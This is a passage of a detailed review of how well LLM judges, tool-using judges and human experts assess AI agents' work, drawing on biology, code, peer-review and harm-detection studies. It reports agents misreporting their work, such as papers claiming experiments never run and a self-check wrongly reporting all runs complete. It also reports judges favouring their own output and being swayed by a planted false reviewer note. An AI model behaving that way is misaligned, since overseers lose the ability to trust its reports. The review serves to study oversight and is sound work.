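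The main outcome was whether a participant completed a series of three biology tasks. Of the 77 people with LLMs, 4 (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a useful benefit. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in the trial and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with LLMs also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

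Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey tacit knowledge better than text can, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. The LLMs often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks. Participants with LLMs submitted their first requests for materials sooner than participants without them, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often. Many participants with LLMs apparently could not tell from reading an answer that it was wrong.

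In a companion study, biology experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) predicted the trial's results. They expected 27.0% of participants with LLMs and 12.0% of those without them to complete the three tasks. Both figures were far too high, and the large benefit they predicted from LLMs did not appear. The trial's organisers had assumed even higher rates, 40.4% and 18.8%, when they decided how many people to recruit. They had consulted experts and run a pilot, but still underestimated how hard the work would be for beginners. They had also expected growing cells to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the participants without LLMs succeeded at it.

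### Better answers on a computer

LLMs made a much larger difference in a study of biology tasks that people can do on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had 57 novices answer difficult questions or complete programming tasks. The novices were allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts also answered, though the experts had no LLMs and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

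The LLMs alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The novices may have asked poor questions, or they may have made good answers worse, since someone who can't judge an answer can't reliably decide when to overrule it.

Both studies measured how well people did a task, not how well they judged someone else's work. The tasks and participants also differed, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that LLMs can improve a beginner's writing about biology far more than their laboratory work. As in Collins's imitation game, good written answers are weak evidence of practical skill.

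### How benchmarks grade written protocols

Some benchmarks use LLM judges to grade written protocols. Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench-Protocol*, collected 149 tasks from changes that scientists had made to published protocols for their own experiments. A model receives the published protocol and a scientist's question about it, such as what is missing from a plan or why a result looks wrong. A rubric lists what a good answer must cover, based on the scientist's actual changes and their effects on later steps. An LLM judge without tools considers each criterion separately and gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points. The final score is

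score = sum of (weight × points) / sum of (weight × 2)

For example, an answer that fully meets a criterion with a weight of 3 and partly meets one with a weight of 1 scores (3 × 2 + 1 × 1) / (3 × 2 + 1 × 2), or 88%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 59.2%. The models did worse on tasks that required tacit knowledge or a sense of which approach an expert would consider best.

At least two scientists with PhDs reviewed every task, and Sivakumar and colleagues kept only those the reviewers rated highly for relevance and accuracy. This review is good evidence that the questions and rubrics make scientific sense. It doesn't show that the judge applies the rubrics correctly, because Sivakumar and colleagues did not compare its grades with an expert's. The rubrics also have a limit that reviewing the text can't remove, because a scientist's change to a protocol shows what an experienced person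 decided to do, but not whether the experiment then worked.

Sivakumar and colleagues compared two LLM judges on 20 of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra, the benchmark's usual judge, and Claude Opus 5 gave the same number of points in 81.2% of cases. The paper reports no significant difference between their scores, but its own figures contradict this. Opus gave all nine models higher scores, averaging 47.1% against Terra's 41.4%, and the margin of error for each model's difference excludes zero. The gap was largest for Opus's own answers, at 10.6 points. That could be a bias towards its own work, or Opus's answers may have contained more borderline cases where a lenient judge would give extra points.

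### Finding and repairing errors in protocols

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LabCompiler*, tested whether models can find and repair mistakes in protocols. The LabCompiler system first checks a written protocol for errors, then translates it into instructions for laboratory machines and people. The benchmark contains 2,000 protocols with one planted error each, and 259 with errors that teams made in iGEM, a synthetic-biology competition.

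Two LLM judges compared each repair with a reference correction and gave the repair 2 points if it fully solved the problem, 1 if it had a minor fault and 0 if it failed. Li and colleagues converted the average to a scale from 0 to 100. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol with the version of LabCompiler that had learned from earlier examples.

| Planted error | GPT-5.6 Sol: error type identified | GPT-5.6 Sol: repair score | LabCompiler: error type identified | LabCompiler: repair score |
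|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 79.6% | 39.0 | 93.8% | 44.4 |
| Vague instruction | 48.2% | 26.8 | 64.2% | 35.3 |
| Wrong quantity or material | 72.6% | 52.6 | 85.6% | 63.9 |
| Contradiction between steps | 48.4% | 55.3 | 66.8% | 72.4 |

Both systems were best at recognising that a step was missing, but they often failed to supply the right one. They correctly classified contradictions less often but repaired them best, probably because a protocol with a contradiction often contains the correct information elsewhere, whereas restoring a missing step requires knowing what belongs there. A reader can therefore be right that a protocol has a problem without being able to say how to fix it.

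Eight biology experts re-scored 30% of the responses without knowing which system had produced them or how the LLM judges had scored them. The experts' average scores were within 2 points of the judges' averages. This supports using the LLM judges to compare systems, but it doesn't show that they score individual repairs correctly. If a judge passed ten bad repairs and rejected ten good ones, its average would still match a perfect judge's. Li and colleagues do not report how often the experts and judges agreed on the same repair.

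Neither benchmark required anyone to carry out the protocols. No published study seems to have compared judges' verdicts on written protocols with the results of running those protocols in a laboratory. The false positive rate is therefore unknown for both LLM judges and experts.

### Sound methods with wrong results

*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct comparison between how good an analysis of experimental data looks and whether its result is right. It gave agents microscope images from 16 published biology studies and had them make measurements, such as counting cells or tracking bacteria. A program gave each run an outcome score from 0 to 1, in most cases by comparing its output files with the original study's results. Separately, an LLM judge read the agent's code, logs, figures and reports, and used a rubric to give the run a process score for its choice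 of methods, quality checks and documentation.

An expert cell biologist applied the same rubric to 20 runs without seeing the judge's decisions. The expert and the judge agreed on 87% of the 922 items that both decided (kappa 0.67). The judge passed 27% of the items the expert failed, and failed 7% of the items the expert passed. These percentages imply that the expert failed roughly 30% of the items, so about a tenth of the judge's passes were wrong by the expert's standard. Agreement was lowest on the choice of tools (kappa 0.47).

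Even a judge that matched the expert perfectly would have predicted the results poorly. The expert's process scores had a correlation of −0.03 with the outcome scores. Five of the 20 runs had outcome scores below 0.1, so almost nothing in their results was correct, yet the expert gave them process scores between 0.74 and 0.82. Twenty runs are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. But across 282 runs, the LLM judge's process scores had a correlation of only 0.29 with the outcomes, and 0.09 after Pan and colleagues excluded runs with outcomes near zero.

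The expert was not asked to predict whether the results were correct, and might have rejected some of these runs if asked. The rubric also leaves out any item that a reader can't decide from the files, so a run may lose no points for leaving little evidence of a quality check.

A careful reader could have noticed faults in some of the failed runs. Agents delivered tables that contradicted their own reports, used detection thresholds they had never checked against the images, or ended with a promise to finish the work. But the rubrics averaged about 64 items per run, and these faults count as only a few items in a process score, even though one bad threshold can ruin a measurement. FrontierCode's blockers are meant to prevent this problem in grading code.

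Other signs an overseer might rely on were no better. Runs with outcome scores below 0.1 took a median of 21 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for runs that scored at least 0.5, so a long, apparently thorough run was not a sign of success. An agent's past results were also an unreliable guide, because its best and worst outcome scores across three attempts at the same task differed by more than 0.2 in 40% of cases.

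## Do expert reviewers of AI work see what lay reviewers and LLM judges miss?

Maintainers found faults in patches that had passed every test. Paid crowd workers gave ratings similar to surgeons' for some operations but not for others. A more direct way to find out what expertise adds is to give the same AI output to specialists, lay people and an LLM judge, then compare their verdicts and reasons.

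### Advice on diet and mental health

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) compared experts, lay people and an LLM judge in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They wrote 25 requests for dietary advice and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. In each field, ten experts (dietitians or clinical psychologists), ten lay people and a judge based on GPT-4 chose the better answer to each request.

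| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Judge with specialists | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as a specialist, with specialists | 68% | 64% |
| Judge with lay people | 80% | 80% |
| Judge told to act as a specialist, with lay people | 76% | 76% |

The LLM judge was a poor substitute for a specialist, since choosing between two answers at random would produce 50% agreement. Its choices were closer to those of lay people. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train models mostly on lay people's preferences.

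The difference seems to rest on few requests. Every figure for the judge is a multiple of 4%, which would be expected if the researchers compared the judge with each group's majority on 25 requests. In that case, the gap between 64% and 80% in dietetics is four requests. The study also doesn't report how often lay people agreed with specialists. In dietetics, the judge differed from specialists 36% of the time and from lay people 20%, so the two groups could have agreed on anywhere from 44% to 84% of choices.

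The specialists' explanations show more clearly what they added. One dietitian wanted an answer to warn a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it told the person what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. Another preferred a short answer because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, and more information could cause needless worry.

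The judge often missed such problems. It tended to repeat details from the answers and treat longer answers as clearer, whereas the specialists considered what a client could use. But it agreed with them that an answer should direct people to professional help.

Every reviewer could read all the text, so GPT-4's errors as a judge didn't come from missing evidence. It may have had the knowledge that vague symptoms don't justify a diagnosis but failed to apply it. The study doesn't show which faults lay people overlooked, because they chose an answer without giving reasons.

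These findings apply best to agents that produce text, such as a report or a treatment plan. When an agent issues a refund, a reviewer also has to find out whether the money moved, and can't do that with specialist knowledge alone. An overseer usually has to accept or reject a single piece of work rather than choose the better of two. Newer models have also replaced GPT-4 as judges.

### Criticisms of scientific papers

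Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists assess reviews of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. The reviews came from the journals' own human reviewers and from three AI agents, which could open the papers' supplementary files and code and search the web. Over 469 hours, the scientists rated 2,960 criticisms on whether each was correct, how significant it was (from 0 to 2), and whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

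| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Average significance of correct criticisms | Sufficient evidence | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

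All three agents made more errors than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more significant. This comparison probably favors the agents, because human reviewers raised almost nine points per paper on average, while the agents were limited to five, and a reviewer with that limit will leave out minor points. In total, the scientists gave top marks on all three measures to 544 criticisms by the best human reviewers and 259 by GPT-5.2, so an author would have received about twice as many useful points from the best human reviewer.

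Of the agents' criticisms, 26% were unlike anything a human reviewer had raised, and the scientists judged about 82% of these to be correct. But human reviewers also missed most of what their colleagues noticed. On average, a second human reviewer raised only about 26% of the first one's points, and an AI agent raised about 27%. A fault that one expert doesn't mention may therefore be obvious to another. The agents' criticisms overlapped with each other much more than the human reviewers' did, so a second agent adds less variety than a second person.

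The scientists complained most often that the agents didn't know what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for omitting the settings needed to reproduce its analysis. The expert confirmed that the settings were missing, but explained that researchers at the CERN laboratory keep them internally and aren't expected to share them. The agent gave the omission too much weight because it didn't know this convention.

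Agents also overlooked information in the files they had. Claude Opus 4.5 claimed that a study of air pollution had not corrected a known bias in its data, although the paper included several lines and an equation on the correction. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to agents losing details when they run out of context space and summarise long material. A fuller record wouldn't help a reviewer who makes this kind of mistake.

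Sometimes the agents saw more than the experts because they looked in more places. GPT-5.2 compared a paper's formula for a quantum wavefunction with the submitted code, and pointed out that readers could not tell which of two versions the authors had used. The expert was impressed, and said that checking code takes too much time to do regularly.

### Work at Epoch AI

Scientific reviewers look for faults, but an employer also has to decide whether the work is good enough to use. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, tested models on tasks its own staff do. The first round, in October, covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standards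 for human work.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. Noticing these faults requires knowing which ideas are new and which results matter, so a lay reader could easily miss them in a well-written report.

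The models also preferred their own output to better human work. An agent that checks its own draft may therefore approve it too early, and a judge based on the same model may repeat the mistake. Claude Opus 5 may have shown the same bias when it graded laboratory protocols. However, Epoch judged the human work better by its own standards, and a small set of tasks from one organisation can't show how common the preference is elsewhere.

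### How often professionals agree

All these comparisons use experts as the standard, but experts often disagree about which work is better. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests models on tasks from professional occupations. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the relevant occupation received the request and reference files and ranked two or more finished pieces of work, without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

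The automated grader seems almost as good as an expert, but agreement rates can make graders look closer than they are. Suppose that one of two pieces of work really is better, and that each expert independently picks it with probability *p*. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.71

which gives a *p* of about 0.82. If the automated grader picks the better work with probability *g*, then

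*pg* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*) = 0.66

and *g* is about 0.75. On these assumptions, the grader would be wrong 25% of the time and a single expert 18% of the time. A majority of three experts would be wrong only about 8% of the time.

Experts' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since people with the same training may share blind spots. Sometimes neither piece of work may be better, and experts may simply prefer different styles or levels of detail. In either case, adding graders would make the verdict more stable but not necessarily more accurate.

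### Reviewers of AI data analyses

Experts can disagree even about whether work has a serious error. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had agents analyse data on four disputed questions, such as whether coffee affects health and whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields read structured summaries of 40 analyses, without knowing that AI had produced them. Three reviewers judged whether each analysis contained an error serious enough that nobody should trust the result.

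On average, reviewers passed 69% of the analyses. Miao and colleagues measured their agreement with Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as Cohen's kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. If two reviewers both pass a share *q* of the analyses, the estimates are

kappa: Pe = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

AC1: Pe = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

As passes become more common, kappa's estimate of chance agreement rises and AC1's falls. This makes AC1 useful when nearly everything passes, because kappa can then be misleading. But a high AC1 may mainly reflect how common passes are.

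The reviewers' average AC1 was only 0.30. With *q* at 0.69, chance agreement under AC1 is 43%, so a score of 0.30 corresponds to raw agreement of about 60%. Kappa would be below 0.1. All three reviewers would therefore have agreed on roughly 16 of the 40 analyses, compared with about 14 if each had passed 69% at random.

An AI reviewer based on GPT-5.4 read the same summaries and matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, or 70%, with an AC1 of 0.52. The majority passed 31 analyses, so a reviewer that passed everything would have matched it on 78%, and the AI reviewer's 70% doesn't show that it could find the faulty ones. The published figures imply that it passed about five of the nine analyses that the majority rejected. However, the human reviewers were so divided that the majority's verdict is an uncertain standard.

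### What the summaries left out

Some of the disagreement may have come from the summaries, which described the variables, sample and statistical method but not how the agents arrived at them. Each agent had tried 100 analyses and chosen one to report. Miao and colleagues had also given the agents opposing beliefs about the question, and the agents' conclusions tended to match these beliefs.

For example, an agent with anti-immigration views and one with pro-immigration views both found that immigration was associated with slightly lower support for welfare. The first treated this as evidence of harm, while the second suspected that differences between countries explained the result and changed the method to remove their effect. Either choice can be reasonable, but agents with opposing views still reached opposing conclusions after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to break any link between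 immigration and support for welfare.

Even a reviewer who is good at statistics can't detect this kind of selection from a summary of the final analysis. The agents' logs contained the other 99 attempts, so a reader with the logs could see what each agent had left out. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that had passed AI review, and 71% of them found a negative effect. A reader can use such a collection to check whether a reported result is typical, but it doesn't show which analysis is correct.

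### Agreement on faults and on verdicts

The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study seem to have agreed with each other much more than the statistical reviewers did. For 27 papers, two scientists independently rated the same 908 criticisms.

| Question about the criticism | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it? | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
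| Does it have enough evidence? | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Most of the agreement about correctness came from criticisms that both scientists called correct. The figures imply that when at least one scientist called a criticism wrong, both did only about a quarter of the time. An AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists on correctness 87.9% of the time, but a rater that called every criticism correct would have matched or nearly matched that rate.

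Reviewers have more room to disagree about a verdict than about individual faults, because they must also decide which faults matter most. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, in 2014 and 2021, in which two committees independently reviewed about a tenth of the submissions. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A single expert's list of faults can therefore be valuable even when their decision to accept or reject the work is unreliable.

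### Conditions set in advance

Reviewers may agree more if an expert decides beforehand what the work must achieve. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists to propose follow-up studies to 15 papers and say what each study would have to show to succeed. A model drafted detailed rubrics from these conditions, and the scientists corrected them. One draft required improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions. The corrected version required substantial improvement on at least four, which leaves a judge less to interpret.

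Nine agents attempted every project, and a tool-using judge based on GPT-6 Astra checked their papers, code and logs. None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed the honesty checks, often because the paper didn't match the code or claimed work the agent had never done. In one run, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to check that its experiments were complete, but based it on a schedule that left out four of them. The program reported that all 41 runs had finished. A reader would have needed the original plan to notice the omission.

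To test the rubrics and the judge, the scientists each read three AI-written papers per project, without knowing which agent had written them, and answered three questions. Lee and colleagues split the answers into separate points and compared those points with the judge's assessments. The table gives counts calculated from their percentages.

| Question | Points the scientists made | Points the rubric covered | Points on which the judge agreed |
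|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve its goal? | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Does it approach the original paper in quality and impact? | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The judge agreed with the scientists on 100%, 80% and 69% of the points the rubrics covered, averaged by paper. If points outside the rubrics count as misses, it captured 78% of the scientists' points about weaknesses and 48% of those about quality and impact.

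The perfect result on goals may be easier to achieve than it looks, because no submission met all of a scientist's success conditions, and a judge that always answered "no" might also have agreed often with the scientists. The comparison also starts from points the scientists made, so it doesn't measure how often the judge found faults they would have rejected.

Even when the grading conditions are fixed, a judge's decision on one difficult condition can change the overall grade. Lee and colleagues had two LLM judges each assess 52 submissions four times. Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly more consistent than GPT-6 Astra on individual conditions, but it gave the same overall grade all four times for only 58% of submissions, compared with 87% for Astra. Opus's inconsistencies were probably more often on conditions that decided the grade.

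The judge had the most trouble with points that depended on the quality of an argument. One scientist complained that a paper on modelling the forces between atoms summarised earlier research without explaining how that research motivated the new method. The judge had rated this discussion as substantive because it compared the method with several others, but the scientist saw that the comparisons gave no reason for designing the method that way.

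## How much does a judge gain by checking the environment itself?

Even an expert reader cannot recover a fact that is missing from the transcript, but a judge with tools sometimes can, by running code, querying databases or opening files before giving a verdict. This access usually improves verdicts, but tool-using judges still misread what they find, and a misleading note can make them abandon a correct conclusion.

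### How a tool-using judge works

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced tool-using judges for agents that write software. One of its tasks asked an agent to create images with the word "FUTURE" hidden in them and save them at a certain resolution in a folder called "results". An LLM judge can read whether the agent reported saving the images, while a tool-using judge can open the folder and check that the images are there at the right resolution.

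A typical tool-using judge works in four steps.

1. It reads the task and works out what must be true if the agent succeeded.
2. It opens the environment as the agent left it. If that environment is no longer running, software restores a saved copy or repeats the agent's recorded actions in a fresh one.
3. It chooses a check, such as a database query, runs it, and uses the result to choose the next one.
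4. It gives a verdict once it has enough evidence or has used up its allowance of checks.

Zhuge and colleagues had three coding agents attempt 55 tasks with a total of 365 requirements. Three experts decided separately whether each agent had met each requirement, then debated until they agreed. Before the debate, pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10 to 30% of requirements. The tool-using judge matched the experts' final decisions about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for an LLM judge. The agents met only about 37% of the requirements, counted individually, so a judge that rejected everything would have been right about 63% of the time, not much less often than the LLM judge.

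### AJ-Bench

In *AJ-Bench*, published in April 2026, Shi, Wang and colleagues tested tool-using judges on a wider range of work. The benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 runs, covering web searches, files and databases, and office software. For all but the searches, they rebuilt the final environment by repeating the agent's actions in order. They scored judges by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

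Giving judges tools raised their F1 by an average of 0.13. GPT-5 mini went from 0.59 to 0.72 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0.64 to 0.77. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.75 without tools, more than GPT-5 mini did with them, although Shi and colleagues conclude that their tool-using judges consistently beat the best judges without tools. A strong model that only reads the transcript can therefore do as well as a weaker one that can also check the environment.

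F1 also doesn't count failed runs that the judge correctly rejects, so it favours lenient judges. Half of the office runs succeeded, so a judge that passed every run would have had a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. That is higher than GPT-5 mini's F1 without tools on any type of office task. The false positive rate is more useful to an overseer.

| Type of task | GPT-5 mini without tools | GPT-5 mini with tools | DeepSeek without tools | DeepSeek with tools |
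|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 42% | 38% | 50% | 49% |
| Databases | 46% | 35% | 70% | 57% |
| Presentations | 14% | 16% | 11% | 11% |
| Text documents | 39% | 28% | 39% | 28% |
| Spreadsheets | 37% | 9% | 33% | 19% |
| Broad web searches | 40% | 18% | 44% | 41% |
| Deep web searches | 39% | 37% | 21% | 36% |

Tools helped a lot with spreadsheets, but DeepSeek still passed about half of the failed file tasks. On deep web searches, which require several linked steps, it passed more failed runs with tools than without. Its F1 rose mainly because it rejected fewer successful runs. On file tasks, the share it rejected fell from 30% to 9%. Some groups are small, and text documents had only 12 failed runs.

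Most of the remaining errors came from how the judge interpreted the evidence it had gathered. When DeepSeek misjudged file tasks, it misinterpreted what a tool returned in 56% of cases and drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence in 37%. It skipped a necessary check in about 5% and used the wrong tool in about 2%.

In one case, an agent had to fix a bug in a computer-vision program but changed an unrelated line. The judge read the whole file but focused on the agent's change and never examined the layer whose input size was wrong. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the judge's lack of subject knowledge, which access to the file could not supply.

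In another task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder. It left one copy of each file where it was. The judge found all seven pairs of duplicates and noticed that the instruction could mean every copy, but decided the agent's interpretation was defensible. The benchmark counted this as a mistake in weighing the evidence, although some users might have agreed with the judge.

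### Programs that read the state

A conventional program can also check the environment. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) wrote such programs for 33 desktop applications and compared them with an LLM judge on 120 runs that people had labelled. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, looked at the most relevant screenshots and could ask for more. It matched the human labels on 95 runs (79%), and the programs did so on 113 (94%).

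Small errors on a crowded screen explain much of the difference. An agent may type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. This looks nearly right in a screenshot, but a program that reads each cell's contents will detect the error.

Before they were corrected, the programs agreed with people only 85% of the time. To find the faults, Wei and colleagues had agents carry out 450 simple practice tasks and compared each program's verdict with that of a language model that had inspected the run. They traced 76 disagreements to errors in the programs and repaired 68. So a reader's verdict can be useful even when a program makes the final decision, because it shows where the program may be wrong.

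The comparison also favours the programs, because Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks that the programs couldn't fully check. For example, a program can confirm that a diagram contains an arrow but may not be able to determine whether the arrow visibly connects the right two boxes.

### VeriCUA and the option of no verdict

Scripts written in advance may check the wrong place. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool-using judge of the same name that explores the environment before deciding what to check. If the task was to save a note, the judge first finds out where the application stores notes. Like the Universal Verifier, it splits the task into separate requirements, but it can also open files and databases to check whether each requirement was met.

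VeriCUA's judge can use an agent's statement that it saved a note to decide where to look, but not as proof that the note exists. The judge can confirm that a requirement was met only with evidence from something lasting, such as a file, and can reject it only if two separate checks both contradict it. If the evidence isn't enough to do either, VeriCUA gives no verdict.

Sun and colleagues compared it with an LLM judge that saw only the task and the final screenshot, and with a script that a model wrote for each task. All three used Gemini 3 Flash.

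| Environment | False positive rate: screenshot judge | False positive rate: script | False positive rate: VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided | VeriCUA's accuracy on those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android phone | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% | 95.1% |
| Desktop computer | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% | 88.7% |
| Scientific software | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

The scripts had full access to the phone's files but still marked slightly more failed attempts as successful there than the screenshot judge did. Access alone was not enough because a model that hadn't explored the application could write a script that queried the wrong location.

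These false positive rates count a missing verdict as a rejection, so some of VeriCUA's advantage comes from runs where it gave no verdict. Even so, it didn't reject more successful runs than the screenshot judge on scientific software, where each passed 24 of 40. Of the 129 failed runs, VeriCUA passed only 7, while the screenshot judge passed 32. A judge that read the whole action log would have been a stronger baseline.

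Reading files mainly helped VeriCUA reach a decision. On the phone tasks, it decided 45% of runs when it could only look at the screen and 82% when it could also run code, with three false positives in each case. The benchmarks' labels are also imperfect. Sun and colleagues estimate that about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives on the desktop tasks were successes that the official check had wrongly marked as failures.

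### Tools that only search the record

Some judges have tools but no access to the environment. In *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), people recorded themselves doing computer tasks, and judges had to decide whether each recording satisfied an instruction. The researchers often paired a recording with a closely related instruction that it didn't fulfil, so half-right cases were common. In one, the instruction asked for a logo with a triangle, but the person had drawn a pentagon.

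Each judge either received the recording all at once or used tools to search through it. On the 528 harder cases, searching raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy from 68.6% to 80.9%, lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's from 77.6% to 70.4%, and barely changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Tools can therefore change a judge's accuracy by changing how it reads, even when they provide no new evidence. To find out what the environment itself adds, researchers have to vary the evidence and keep the judge the same.

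### The same judge with different evidence

Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) did this in November, in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*. Their judges had to decide whether an agent had caused harm, not whether it had completed a task. In their invented example, an agent emails a presentation to a group, as asked. The record looks like routine internal mail, but the group's membership list, which is not in the record, includes someone outside the company.

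Within each comparison, every judge used the same model, definition of harm and reasoning setting. The record judge received the task, all tool calls and the agent's final message. The state judge could inspect the environment but not change it, and it never saw the record. Both judges gave a verdict on 127 confirmed harms.

| Environment | Both judges caught it | Only the state judge | Only the record judge | Neither | Total |
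|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and shell commands | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 | 44 |
| Web browser | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 22 |
| General computer use | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 61 |
| All | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 | 127 |

The record judge caught 76 harms (60%) and the state judge 99 (78%). Flagging a run whenever either judge reported harm would have caught 109 (86%).

The gain from checking the environment's state depended heavily on the environment, and may also have depended on where the ground truth came from. For the file and browser tasks, a separate program confirmed each harm by inspecting the environment, so every confirmed harm had left a trace there. For general computer use, people labelled the runs by reading the record, and the record judge did slightly better than the state judge. Neither kind of label can show how often harms that leave a trace in the environment, or harms that appear in the record,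 occur in ordinary use.

The state judge could also make dozens of checks, while the record judge answered in a single step. Part of the state judge's advantage could come from this extra effort, as the results for GPT-5.5 in AgentHorizon suggest.

Some of the record judge's errors weren't caused by missing evidence. In the file and browser tasks, it often excused an action it had seen. In 52% of the harms it missed, it described the action as following the user's instructions, and in 35% as routine. It rarely gave either reason when it caught a harm.

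The state judge also missed some harms. It couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed, whereas the record contained the deletion command. In another case, the harmful effect had not yet appeared when the judge checked the environment. In eight of the ten harms that only the record judge caught, an agent followed an instruction it should have refused but changed nothing in the environment.

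### False alarms

In the 86 harmless runs of general computer use, the record judge raised 6 false alarms, the state judge 14, and the two together 15. Adding the state judge to the record judge caught 6 more harms in general computer use but raised 9 more false alarms, so most of the additional alerts were wrong.

Neither judge raised a false alarm in the browser tasks, but the state judge gave no verdict on 26 of the 53 harmless runs. Someone would still have to review those runs or accept them unchecked.

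Disagreement between the judges is a useful warning. In general computer use, they agreed on 123 of 147 runs and were wrong on 19 of those, or 15%, while their combined verdict was wrong on 20% of all runs. An overseer could review only the 24 disagreements, 14 of which were real harms, but would then miss 14 other harms in runs that both judges passed.

### Why one judge with all the evidence did worse

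Setia and colleagues also tried giving one judge both the record and access to the environment. This combined judge caught 102 of the 127 harms, seven fewer than two separate verdicts caught. In general computer use, it caught 42 harms and raised 14 false alarms, while the separate verdicts caught 47 and raised 15, so greater reluctance to flag harm doesn't explain the difference.

The combined judge investigated less than the state judge. Across the 150 runs of general computer use, it averaged 12.6 tool calls per run, while the state judge averaged 24.1. Counting only calls that gathered evidence, the averages were 7.4 and 18.5. Both had the same limit on effort, but the combined judge seems to have relied on the record instead of checking it. In one browser case, the state judge found the harm, but the same judge with the record reported none.

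Some of those omitted checks may have been unnecessary, because a judge can use the record to decide where to look. The study doesn't show that fewer checks caused the misses. A simpler reason for the gap is that flagging a run whenever two judges disagree preserves a correct warning from either one, whereas a single judge has to settle the conflict and may do so wrongly.

Overall, the combined judge caught 102 harms and the state judge 99, so adding the record to a judge that can check the environment helped slightly, but less than asking for a separate verdict on each kind of evidence. Setia and colleagues write in their abstract that the combined judge missed more harms than the state judge, but their counts show this only for the browser tasks, where the combined judge missed two and the state judge missed one.

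### A false note from an earlier reviewer

A judge can also check the environment thoroughly and still give way to someone else's opinion. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), also from November, tested four tool-using judges on five sets of tasks. The judges had the full record and could run code, query databases and inspect files. Each first judged a run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite conclusion.

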